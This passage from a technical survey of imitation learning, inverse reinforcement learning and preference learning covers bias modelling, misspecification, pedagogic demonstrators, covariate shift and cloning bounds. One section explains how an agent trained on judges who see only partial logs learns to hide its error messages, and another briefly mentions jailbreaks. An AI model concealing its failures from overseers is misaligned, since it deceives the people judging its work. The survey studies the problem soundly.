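Here $\pi_r$ is the policy that maximises the reward $r$ minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The first term is the IRL objective and the second is the Bradley–Terry objective. If $w_{\text{demo}}$ is zero, the method reduces to the usual one of fitting a reward to comparisons and then optimising a policy for it.

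Training alternates between updating the reward and updating the policy. For each prompt with a demonstrated answer, the current policy writes its own answer. The reward update then raises the score of the demonstrated answer relative to the policy's, and the score of each answer that people preferred relative to the one they rejected. The policy then takes a reinforcement-learning step on the new reward. In one test, adding demonstrations raised the reward model's average accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 71.2% to 72.6%, and nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions.

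The method always counts the demonstrated answer as better than the model's own. Zeng and colleagues consider this reasonable when the demonstrations are of high quality. But if the model writes better answers than the demonstrator, these labels are wrong and the first term penalises the improvement, much as the automatic labels did in Breakout. Human comparisons can correct this only if they include the new answers and $w_{\text{demo}}$ is small enough for the comparisons to outweigh the demonstrations.

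## What does each method assume about the people it learns from?

Ibarz and colleagues automatically ranked the expert's play above the learner's, which assumes that the expert plays better. Every method relies on some assumption like this. A recorded action or a judge's choice is evidence about a goal only if we know how people's behaviour depends on their goals. That relationship is complicated because people misjudge risks, give in to temptation and disagree with each other.

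### Copying a person who knows more

Behavioural cloning and GAIL assume the least about the demonstrator. Neither models why the demonstrator acts, so the demonstrator can be inconsistent or far from optimal, as long as the behaviour is worth copying. The learner will also copy the demonstrator's faults, such as a driver's habit of braking late.

Copying a person's behaviour also assumes that the behaviour suits the learner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person whose morning behaviour shows a desire for coffee. A robot that copied the behaviour would pour itself a cup, whereas a useful robot would make coffee for the person.

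Copying also fails when the demonstrator can see something that the learner cannot. Suppose that in each run the floor is wet on one side of the rug, and left and right are equally likely. The demonstrator sees the water and walks on the dry side, but the robot's camera does not detect it. In the robot's recordings, the demonstrator goes left half the time and right half the time for no visible reason. A robot trained by cloning therefore chooses a side at random and walks on the wet one in half of its runs. GAIL does no better, because a discriminator with the same camera images cannot distinguish this robot from the demonstrator. Maximum-entropy IRL learns equal rewards for the two sides.

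The best plan for the robot may be to touch the floor before choosing a side. The demonstrator never needed that step, so no demonstration includes it, and recording more demonstrations would not help.

### Mistakes with a pattern

IRL needs a model of how behaviour follows from goals. According to Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most IRL algorithms use one of three. The simplest is that the demonstrator always acts optimally. Another is maximum causal entropy, where the demonstrator balances reward against randomness. The third is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

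$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big).$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. With two actions worth 3 and 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.5, 88% if it is 1 and 98% if it is 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge who compares two clips likewise makes fewer errors as the difference in their rewards grows.

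Researchers still use such models partly for mathematical reasons. For example, Xu and colleagues assume a maximum-entropy expert in their 2026 theory of adversarial imitation to rule out constant rewards.

The noisy models can infer the wrong reward when mistakes are systematic. Suppose a demonstrator wrongly believes that furniture blocks the short way to the door, and so takes the long way in 95% of runs. A noisily rational person would do this only if the return for the long way were higher by $\log 19 \approx 2.94$. The learner therefore infers that people prefer the long way, and further recordings of this behavior strengthen this inference.

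*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student wanted neither to lose sleep nor to miss the deadline. People commonly underestimate how long a task will take, and a learner that models this bias can correct for it. But correcting for the wrong bias can be just as misleading as correcting for none. If the learner instead assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

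A bias can even be useful if the learner knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can tell nothing about the two rewards from this choice. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which one it is.

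### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

If the person's biases are unknown, the learner might try to infer them together with the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

A planner, $p$, is a rule that turns a reward into a policy, so a person with reward $R$ follows the policy $\pi = p(R)$. The planner includes all the person's skill and biases. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. For example, a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$.

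The most troubling case reverses both signs. Define $-p$ as the planner that treats every reward as $p$ would treat its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Someone who walks straight to a door may be planning well to reach it, or may want to avoid it and be planning as badly as possible. Demonstrations in several environments often resolve other ambiguities in IRL, such as reward shaping. They don't resolve this one, because both explanations imply the same behaviour in every environment.

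When two explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to a program's length, so the door-avoider's description is about as short as the door-seeker's.

Some absurd descriptions are close to the shortest possible. One combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Any description that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and this one adds only a few lines. A realistic description would have to include much more, such as how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. For example, seeing an irrelevant number first changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will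 pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about reversed signs, assuming a programming language in which basic operations such as negation are short. Their claim that realistic descriptions are longer than absurd ones is a conjecture, which they support mainly with evidence that people's judgments of rationality are complicated and variable.

If we assume nothing about the planner, any policy could do badly. For every policy, there is a possible reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward.

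Comparisons have the same problem. A judge who always picks the better clip under $R$ gives the same answers as one who always picks the worse clip under $-R$. Preference learning avoids the problem only by assuming that people choose what they prefer.

Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to infer people's goals. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgments often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose looking for a minimal set to build into the learner.

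The weak assumption that people are better at achieving their goals than at defeating them is enough to exclude the door-avoider. But it does not exclude the description in which people always do exactly what they want. That description makes everyone perfectly rational, so a learner that strongly favours rational explanations will tend to choose it and treat every mistake as a goal. Excluding it requires a further restriction on the planner or the reward.

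### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested methods that assume a person plans the same way in similar environments. The methods also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the person's reward in some of the tasks. The reward depends only on the state, which rules out a reward for doing whatever the person did.

The learner represents the person's planner as a neural network that takes in a map and a reward and produces a policy. If the rewards for some tasks are known, the learner first trains the network on those tasks, then keeps it fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards until the network reproduces the person's behaviour. If no rewards are known, the learner first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

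The tests used 8,000 policies from simulated demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids. There were six kinds of demonstrator: one with no bias, two that overvalued immediate rewards, one that planned only a short way ahead, one that was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one that was underconfident. Each kind was tested with and without random errors. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner earned using the inferred rewards, averaged over the six kinds.

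| How the learner models the demonstrator | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choices | 87% | 47% |
| Assumes noisily rational choices | 75% | 85% |
| Learns the biases, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learns the biases, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |
| Assumes near-optimal choices, exact planner instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

Learning the biases worked better on average than assuming either standard model. But it did no better than assuming optimal choices for demonstrators without random errors, and only slightly better than assuming noisy rationality for demonstrators with them, unless the learner knew some of the rewards. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding out whether the demonstrator makes random errors, rather than from identifying a particular bias. The clearest exception was demonstrators that overvalued immediate rewards and also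 made random errors. For these demonstrators, a learner that knew some of the rewards earned about 99% of the maximum, compared with about 76% when assuming noisy rationality.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning biases. The last row supports this for demonstrators without random errors, where an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person earned 96%. The exact planner did badly on demonstrators with random errors, probably because its model allowed for too little noise.

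The learner without any known rewards had to start from an optimal planner to do well. Without that start, it earned only 3% of the maximum, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Real people may be harder to learn from than these simulated demonstrators, because a person can have different biases in different tasks.

### How wrong can the model be?

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how much error IRL can tolerate. Skalse and Abate worked this out for the three standard models in 2022, assuming unlimited data. The model of perfect optimality tolerates no error. Boltzmann rationality tolerates a lot. The learned reward has the correct optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes the best action in each state more often than any worse one, whatever the exact probabilities. Maximum causal entropy falls in between.

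This tolerance does not cover systematic mistakes. The person who wrongly believes that the short way is blocked takes the worse route most of the time, which the condition rules out.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that the learned reward can be far from the true one even when the error in either is small. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in the opposite order. However small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the learned and true rewards can reach at least 0.5. In their 2022 work, they had required the learned reward to have exactly the right optimal policies, and they had expected small errors in the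 discount factor or the dynamics to lead to a similar reward.

Reward shaping explains why. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95 but the demonstrator's is 0.94. The learner can add the shaping term $0.95\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to its reward and fit the demonstrations equally well. But the terms no longer cancel when the discount factor is 0.94, and each step leaves a remainder of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$. If the potential is 100 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, the robot gets an extra reward of 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen, although the demonstrator had no interest in going there.

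Errors in the learner's model of the dynamics have a similar effect. In the wet-tiles example, if that model gives the robot equal chances of reaching the rug and the wall, moving 50 points of reward from the wall to the rug leaves the predicted average reward for rolling forward unchanged. If the robot actually reaches the rug 51% of the time, the same change raises the true average by 1. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result on dynamics to every model in which the demonstrator's policy follows from the optimal action values $Q^*$.

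Small errors in the observed policy can matter even more. A demonstrator who goes left 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like one who goes left 49.9% of the time, but the first prefers left and the second prefers right. Confusing the two does little harm if the demonstrator hardly cares about the direction, but someone who cares a lot and makes many random errors would behave the same way.

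These are worst cases. The kitchen example requires a potential that is large compared with the task's own rewards, and a method that favours small rewards would be unlikely to produce such a reward. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting the set of possible rewards to exclude such cases, but this helps only if the true reward remains in the set. They also recommend combining demonstrations with other data and inspecting the learned reward before using it.

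The results matter most when the aim is to find out what a person wants. For imitating the person in the same environment, a learned reward can be far from the true one and still produce the right behaviour.

### Demonstrators who teach

A person who knows that a robot is watching may act differently than they would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this situation as a game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows what that reward is, so the human has a reason to teach it and the robot has a reason to learn it.

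In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and only the human knows $\theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the robot expects this, it concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the human's items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

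Acting optimally is not always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects optimal behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed this in simulation with a robot that used maximum-entropy IRL to learn where the rewards lay on a grid. An optimal demonstrator went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstrator also visited other areas with high rewards. Across 500 random rewards, the robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations than after the optimal ones.

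Building robots to expect teaching is risky, even if people do teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that knows the pavement is allowed and has to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is forbidden, both a teacher and a person who is not teaching take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a teacher always takes it to make the point, while a person who is not teaching is equally likely to take either route. So if the grass is allowed and someone who is not teaching takes the pavement, a robot that expects teaching will wrongly conclude that the grass is forbidden.

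Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes ordinary behaviour, it concludes that the grass is forbidden with probability 2/3. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. But someone who isn't teaching takes the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed, and a robot that assumes teaching will then be certain and wrong.

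Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is always at least as bad as the opposite one. Let $U$ be the payoff that the person and the robot share. The proof uses only two facts: teaching helps a robot that expects ordinary behaviour, and that robot is the best match for a person who behaves ordinarily. Therefore

$$U(\text{teaching person, robot expects ordinary}) \;\ge\; U(\text{ordinary person, robot expects ordinary}) \;\ge\; U(\text{ordinary person, robot expects teaching}).$$

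They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 online workers moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. In half of the experiment, the workers only earned points. In the other half, they also earned a bonus based on how well another person learned from their demonstration. Each robot had to work out which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, a robot that expected teaching did worst with people who were not teaching. Unexpectedly, it also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

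One reason is that people differ. The model of teaching fit only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the model of ordinary behaviour did. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. This drop accounts for only part of the gap, so the workers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

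Milli and Dragan prove that one model can predict people's actions more accurately than another and still be worse for inferring their goals. Some actions reveal the goal under either model, so predicting them more accurately does not improve the inference. The inference depends on how the model explains actions that could serve several goals.

Demonstrations meant to teach also cause trouble for methods that only copy. The workers who were trying to teach often circled over tiles to show that the tiles were safe. A cloned policy would repeat the circles, although they serve no purpose outside teaching.

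### Judges who see only part of what happened

Preference learning assumes that judges know what they are comparing. But a judge may see only a summary, a log or a few camera angles, and have to guess the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies this problem with examples such as a software agent that installs drivers and can hide its error messages from the log.

In a simplified version, a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1. The agent can either keep a full log or leave it blank. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, its average score with full logs is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the judge believes that 90% of blank logs come from successful installations, every blank log scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training on these judgments teaches the agent to hide its errors, even though the judge correctly compares what it can see.

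Hiding errors benefits the agent whenever the judge thinks the agent is more reliable than it is. A suspicious judge who believes that only half of blank logs are successes gives them a score of 0, so the agent does better with full logs. But with a suspicious judge, the agent also benefits from working to make its successes visible, even if that work does nothing for the task.

To fix this, the learner needs information about what the judge saw and what the judge believed about the parts they did not see, rather than a better reward network or more comparisons.

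### Judges who disagree

Developers usually fit a single reward to comparisons pooled from many judges. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judges' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge was following.

Pooling comparisons from different judges can reverse the ranking of two answers, even if each judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose that for 60% of judges answer A is worth 3 more than answer B, and for the other 40% it is worth 10 less, perhaps because it would harm them. A judge in the first group picks A 95% of the time, and a judge in the second almost never does. A therefore wins 57% of all comparisons, and the fitted reward scores it 0.29 above B. But averaged over the judges, A is worth 2.2 less than B (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 =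 −2.2).

The model can't accurately estimate how strongly the minority objects, because once a judge nearly always picks B, a stronger objection barely changes that judge's answers.

Distributional preference learning estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that judges may disagree because of hidden context, meaning information missing from the model's input. Developers can use the range to train the policy to avoid answers that might score very badly. The paper links hidden context to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse.

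It does not establish when the estimated range is accurate. If the data cover only the two answers above and don't record who judged them, a 57% win rate could also come from identical judges who value A 0.29 more than the other answer. To tell the two cases apart, the learner needs comparisons with other answers or information about the judges.

### One formula for demonstrations and comparisons

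Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of human feedback as a noisily rational choice. The person chooses an option $c$ from a set $C$. A function $\psi$, called the grounding, translates each option into a robot trajectory, whose return $G$ the learner can calculate. The probability of the choice is

$$P(c \mid C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, G(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, G(\psi(c'))\big)}.$$

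The Bradley–Terry model and maximum-entropy IRL are special cases of the same formula and differ only in the set $C$. The table shows how the formula covers other kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Options the person chose from | Trajectory that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The chosen clip |
| Demonstration | All possible trajectories | The demonstrated one |
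| Pushing the robot's arm | All possible pushes | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | What the robot has done so far, followed by standing still |
| Praise or punishment | Praise or punishment | What the robot did, for praise; what the person had expected, for punishment |

A robot can therefore treat being switched off as evidence that the person preferred it to stand still rather than do what it was about to do, and it can use that evidence to avoid similar plans later.

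The learner combines several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. It can also select which kind to collect next. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were most informative early on, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were more useful later for refining the reward estimate.

Each kind of feedback has its own $\beta$, and the formula does not supply the right value for it. If the learner overestimates $\beta$ for one kind, it will give that feedback too much weight. Multiplying the probabilities also treats each choice as independent evidence, so if a judge misunderstands the task and makes the same mistake in ten comparisons, the learner counts that mistake ten times.

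A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had. The options in a comparison are known because the person was shown them, but a method that learns from demonstrations has to assume what else the person could have done. If someone in a wheelchair takes the long way because the short way has a step, a learner that counts the short way as an option will infer that the person prefers the long one. Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that such errors can be catastrophic.

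Combining the wishes of several people also remains an open problem. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

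## What happens when the learner reaches states the demonstrator never visited?

Recordings contain only the states the demonstrator reached, so a learner has gaps in its data even if its model of the demonstrator is correct. A good driver rarely drifts onto the verge, so recordings of good driving hardly ever include steering back onto the road. A learner that makes small errors will drift there sooner or later, with little or no training in what to do next. This problem is called covariate shift, and researchers disagree about how much it harms behavioural cloning.

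### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a cloned policy chooses a different action from the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits. If the task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; T^2 \varepsilon.$$

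With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is the maximum for any policy. So 99% accuracy on the recordings does not guarantee that the learner will do better than the worst possible policy.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the worst case with a cliff, where one wrong action leaves the learner at the bottom for the rest of the run. Suppose a policy chooses wrongly in the first of 100 recorded states and correctly in the rest. Its error rate on the recordings is 1%, yet it spends every run at the bottom. If it instead had a 1% chance of slipping at each step, it would spend about 37 of the 100 steps at the bottom on average. If mistakes had no lasting effect, only 1 step would go wrong on average.

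The damage therefore depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds it using $u$, the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy that errs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states it visits itself has an extra cost of at most $uT\varepsilon$. If the expert can recover at once, $u$ is about 1 and the bound falls from 100 to 1. On the cliff, $u$ is 100, so the bound stays at 100.

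The two bounds measure $\varepsilon$ over different states. Cloning keeps the error small in the states the expert visits, but the better bound requires a small error in the states the learner visits, and the recordings don't include the correct actions for those.

### Asking the expert

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), gets the missing answers from the expert:

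1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything collected so far and return to step 2.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies provably has an error rate on the states it visits that is close to the lowest any single policy could achieve on all the states collected.

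One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. A cloned policy did not improve with more laps of demonstrations, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not include recovering from mistakes. DAgger collected one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never drove the kart off the track.

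In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned Mario often got stuck right up against an obstacle, where the expert had never been. DAgger's Mario also got stuck there in the early rounds, but it learned to jump free from the actions the expert chose for those positions. It ended up covering about 3,000 units per stage, and the stages averaged about 4,250 units in length.

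The gain was smaller on a third task, in which the learner read handwritten words one letter at a time and used each guess to help predict the next letter. A learner trained with the previous letter always correct reached 83.6% accuracy, and one trained with DAgger reached 85.5%. Errors had little chance to compound because only a small part of the input depended on the learner's earlier guesses.

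DAgger's drawback is that the expert's job is difficult and often impractical. In driving, for example, a person has to give quick, accurate steering commands while the car follows different ones.

### Practising instead of asking

GAIL needs no further answers from the expert because it learns from the consequences of its own actions. When a learner falls off the cliff during practice, the discriminator can penalise the wrong action and every later step at the bottom, where the expert never goes, whereas cloning counts the fall as a single error.

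Swamy and colleagues turned this difference into a general theory based on moments. A moment is the average value of some function over a policy's behaviour, such as the feature expectations in Abbeel and Ng's method. If the learner matches the expert's moments for every function in a class that includes the true reward, it earns the same return. The theory groups imitation methods by which functions they match and whose states they use to match them. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the average mismatch per step left after training, and the bounds omit constant factors.

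| What the learner matches | Examples | Practice needed? | Expert on call? | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, in its own states | GAIL | Yes | No | $\varepsilon T$ |
| Action values, in the expert's states | Cloning, ValueDICE | No | No | $\varepsilon T^2$ |
| The expert's action values, in its own states | DAgger | Yes | Yes | $u\,\varepsilon T$ |

GAIL seems to have the best bound while requiring the least from the expert, but it is hard to keep the learner's mismatch with the expert small over whole runs. Suppose each step offers two actions that lead to different places, and the expert always goes right. Over 20 steps there are more than a million possible routes, and a learner that practises may have to search through them, whereas a cloned policy only has to make 20 separate choices between two actions.

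Practice doesn't remove the cliff either, so a learner with a 1% chance of slipping at each step still loses about 37 of 100 steps on average, whichever method trained it. To keep its average mismatch at 0.01, it has to slip about 50 times less often.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from earlier theory and experiments that adversarial imitation overcomes cloning's compounding errors.

### Three regimes

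Cloning often works even though covariate shift can be so harmful. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* by dividing problems into three regimes.

In the easy regime, the learner's network can represent the expert's policy, so with enough data the error rate falls to zero and no errors compound. In the hard regime, the network cannot represent the expert's policy, and the learner reaches some states the expert never visits. Spencer and colleagues argue that the learner then has to keep asking the expert what to do.

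They call the regime between these two the Goldilocks regime. The network still cannot represent the expert, but the expert occasionally visits every state that the learner reaches. If the learner is never in any state more than $C$ times as often as the expert, cloning's extra cost is at most $CuT\varepsilon$, or 10 in the running example if $C$ is 10 and $u$ is 1. Their method, ALICE, reduces this to about 1 using a simulator and the original recordings. It runs the learner in the simulator, estimates how much more often the learner visits each state than the expert did, and gives recorded states more weight in training the higher that ratio is. If the demonstrator swerved onto the verge twice in 100 hours but the learner does so often, those two recoveries would count for far more than their share of the data.

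The moment-matching result assumes that the learner can represent the expert, and so can make the mismatch arbitrarily small. The result therefore doesn't contradict the claim about the hard regime, even though GAIL learns without querying the expert.

Spencer and colleagues also found that the standard simulated robot tasks belong to the easy regime. With 25 demonstrated trajectories, cloning reached 92% of the expert's score on Hopper, 97% on Walker, 103% on HalfCheetah and 80% on Ant, where results varied a lot between runs. These tasks, like Li and colleagues' later experiments on complete recordings, therefore provide little evidence about how well adversarial methods handle covariate shift.

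### When cloning avoids the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went further and proved that ordinary cloning often has no penalty for long tasks at all. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard version that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state and is one of a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that the learner can represent. With $n$ demonstrated trajectories and a total reward between 0 and $R$, the loss in return is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

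$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The task's length does not appear in the bound. With a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations, 95% confidence and a total reward of at most 1, the loss is at most 0.14, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If the learner can instead earn up to 1 at every step, $R$ equals the task's length $T$, and the bound grows linearly with $T$ rather than quadratically.

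The proof counts errors per trajectory instead of per step. The learner and the expert take the same actions, and so reach the same states, until they first disagree. The chance that the learner departs from the expert at some point in its own run therefore equals the chance that they disagree at some point in the expert's run. The policy that always goes wrong at the top of the cliff has an error rate of 1% per step but 100% per trajectory. It disagrees with the expert in every demonstration, so a few demonstrations are enough to rule it out.

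Task length can still affect the loss through the size of $\Pi$. If one network chooses the actions at every step, $\Pi$ need not grow with the length, but if the learner has a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ does grow and the earlier penalty for longer tasks returns. Learning is also slower from an expert whose actions are partly random, because the loss then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length.

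Foster and colleagues also proved that asking the expert cannot improve on these bounds in general, although it helps in particular cases. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had reached a similar worst-case conclusion about DAgger. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert's first action follows a complicated random rule, but the second action can easily correct any mistake. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the correction from a few queries.

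In the experiments, the loss did not grow with the task's length on a simulated walker or in the Atari game Beam Rider, but it did when a language model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order. Longer sequences seemed to require a more complex expert, which is consistent with the theory.

### Continuous actions and learners that cannot copy the expert

Two papers from 2025 reach less favourable conclusions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out that Foster and colleagues' argument depends on the learner choosing exactly the expert's action. This is possible when the learner picks from a list of buttons or words, but with a steering angle, even turning 3.01 degrees instead of 3 counts as a disagreement, so the chance of at least one disagreement in the trajectory is essentially 100%.

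They proved that the learner's error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows by 10% per step is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves, and the expert's actions change smoothly with the state.

In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert, and cannot tell from the demonstrations which system is real. Each expert's policy keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well on the demonstrations therefore destabilises one of the two systems.

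The result covers every method that learns from recordings alone, including IRL without practice, but not GAIL, because GAIL practises in the real system and that practice would reveal which system it is.

Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to reduce the problem without practice. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time and carries them out without observing the new states. In a stable system, this lets errors shrink before the policy reacts to them. In a simulation of a deliberately difficult system, ordinary cloning built up large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, did better, and better still when it committed to four or eight actions at once. Over longer runs, though, all the learned policies did worse than sending random commands or none at all.

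More varied demonstrations help too. Plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path and the expert keeps the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. If the system is unstable and the demonstrations are not spread out, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth.

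These are worst cases. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its loss did not grow with the length of the task.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot reproduce the expert's behaviour however much data they have. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a robot without a sense of touch may be unable to insert a peg as deftly as a person. Such a learner cannot avoid some mistakes, and it needs practice to find out which ones have serious consequences.

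To reduce practice, some IRL methods start the learner in states from the demonstrations instead of at the beginning of the task. This avoids a long search, but it can waste effort if the learner is weaker than the expert. A humanoid might learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point without ever being able to get there. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues proved that it is better to also start from states that a good policy within the learner's abilities would reach. Nobody knows that policy in advance, but recordings of mediocre robot behaviour may contain many of the same states. Adding states from such recordings to the starting points improved results in their experiments on control and locomotion tasks.

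The conclusions about cloning differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether the learner can make its chance of ever departing from the expert small. The table assumes the expert always acts the same way in the same state.

| Setting | How cloning's worst case grows with length $T$ | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The learner can represent the expert; separate actions; limited total reward | Not at all | More demonstrations |
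| The same, with a reward at every step | In proportion to $T$ | More demonstrations |
| The learner cannot represent the expert | With $T^2$ | Practice, or asking the expert |
| Continuous actions, smooth policy | Exponentially | Action chunks, more varied demonstrations, practice |

### The driver who copies the brake light

A cloned policy can also fail because it predicts the expert's actions from the wrong clue. In the standard example, a camera records the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes how a policy trained on these images learns to brake only when the light is already on. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to use the road instead.

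A policy that only repeats the driver's previous action can score well on recorded drives and still fail on the road. Suppose a drive has 1,000 frames and the driver presses or releases the brake ten times. The policy is right in the other 990 frames, or 99% of the time. But when the policy drives the car, it repeats its own previous action, so if it starts with the brake released, it will never brake.

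De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found this effect in several benchmark control tasks and in realistic driving. They call it causal misidentification, because the policy treats an effect of braking as its cause. This explains why giving a policy more information can make it worse. Each extra input is another one the policy could rely on, and the input that best predicts the recorded actions may stop predicting the right action once the learner is in control.

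Spencer and colleagues disagree with the causal explanation. In the experiments they examined, the recordings contained everything that had influenced the expert, so cloning would learn the right rule from unlimited data covering every combination of road and dashboard. They attribute the failure to ordinary covariate shift, made worse because the policy's past actions affect its inputs.

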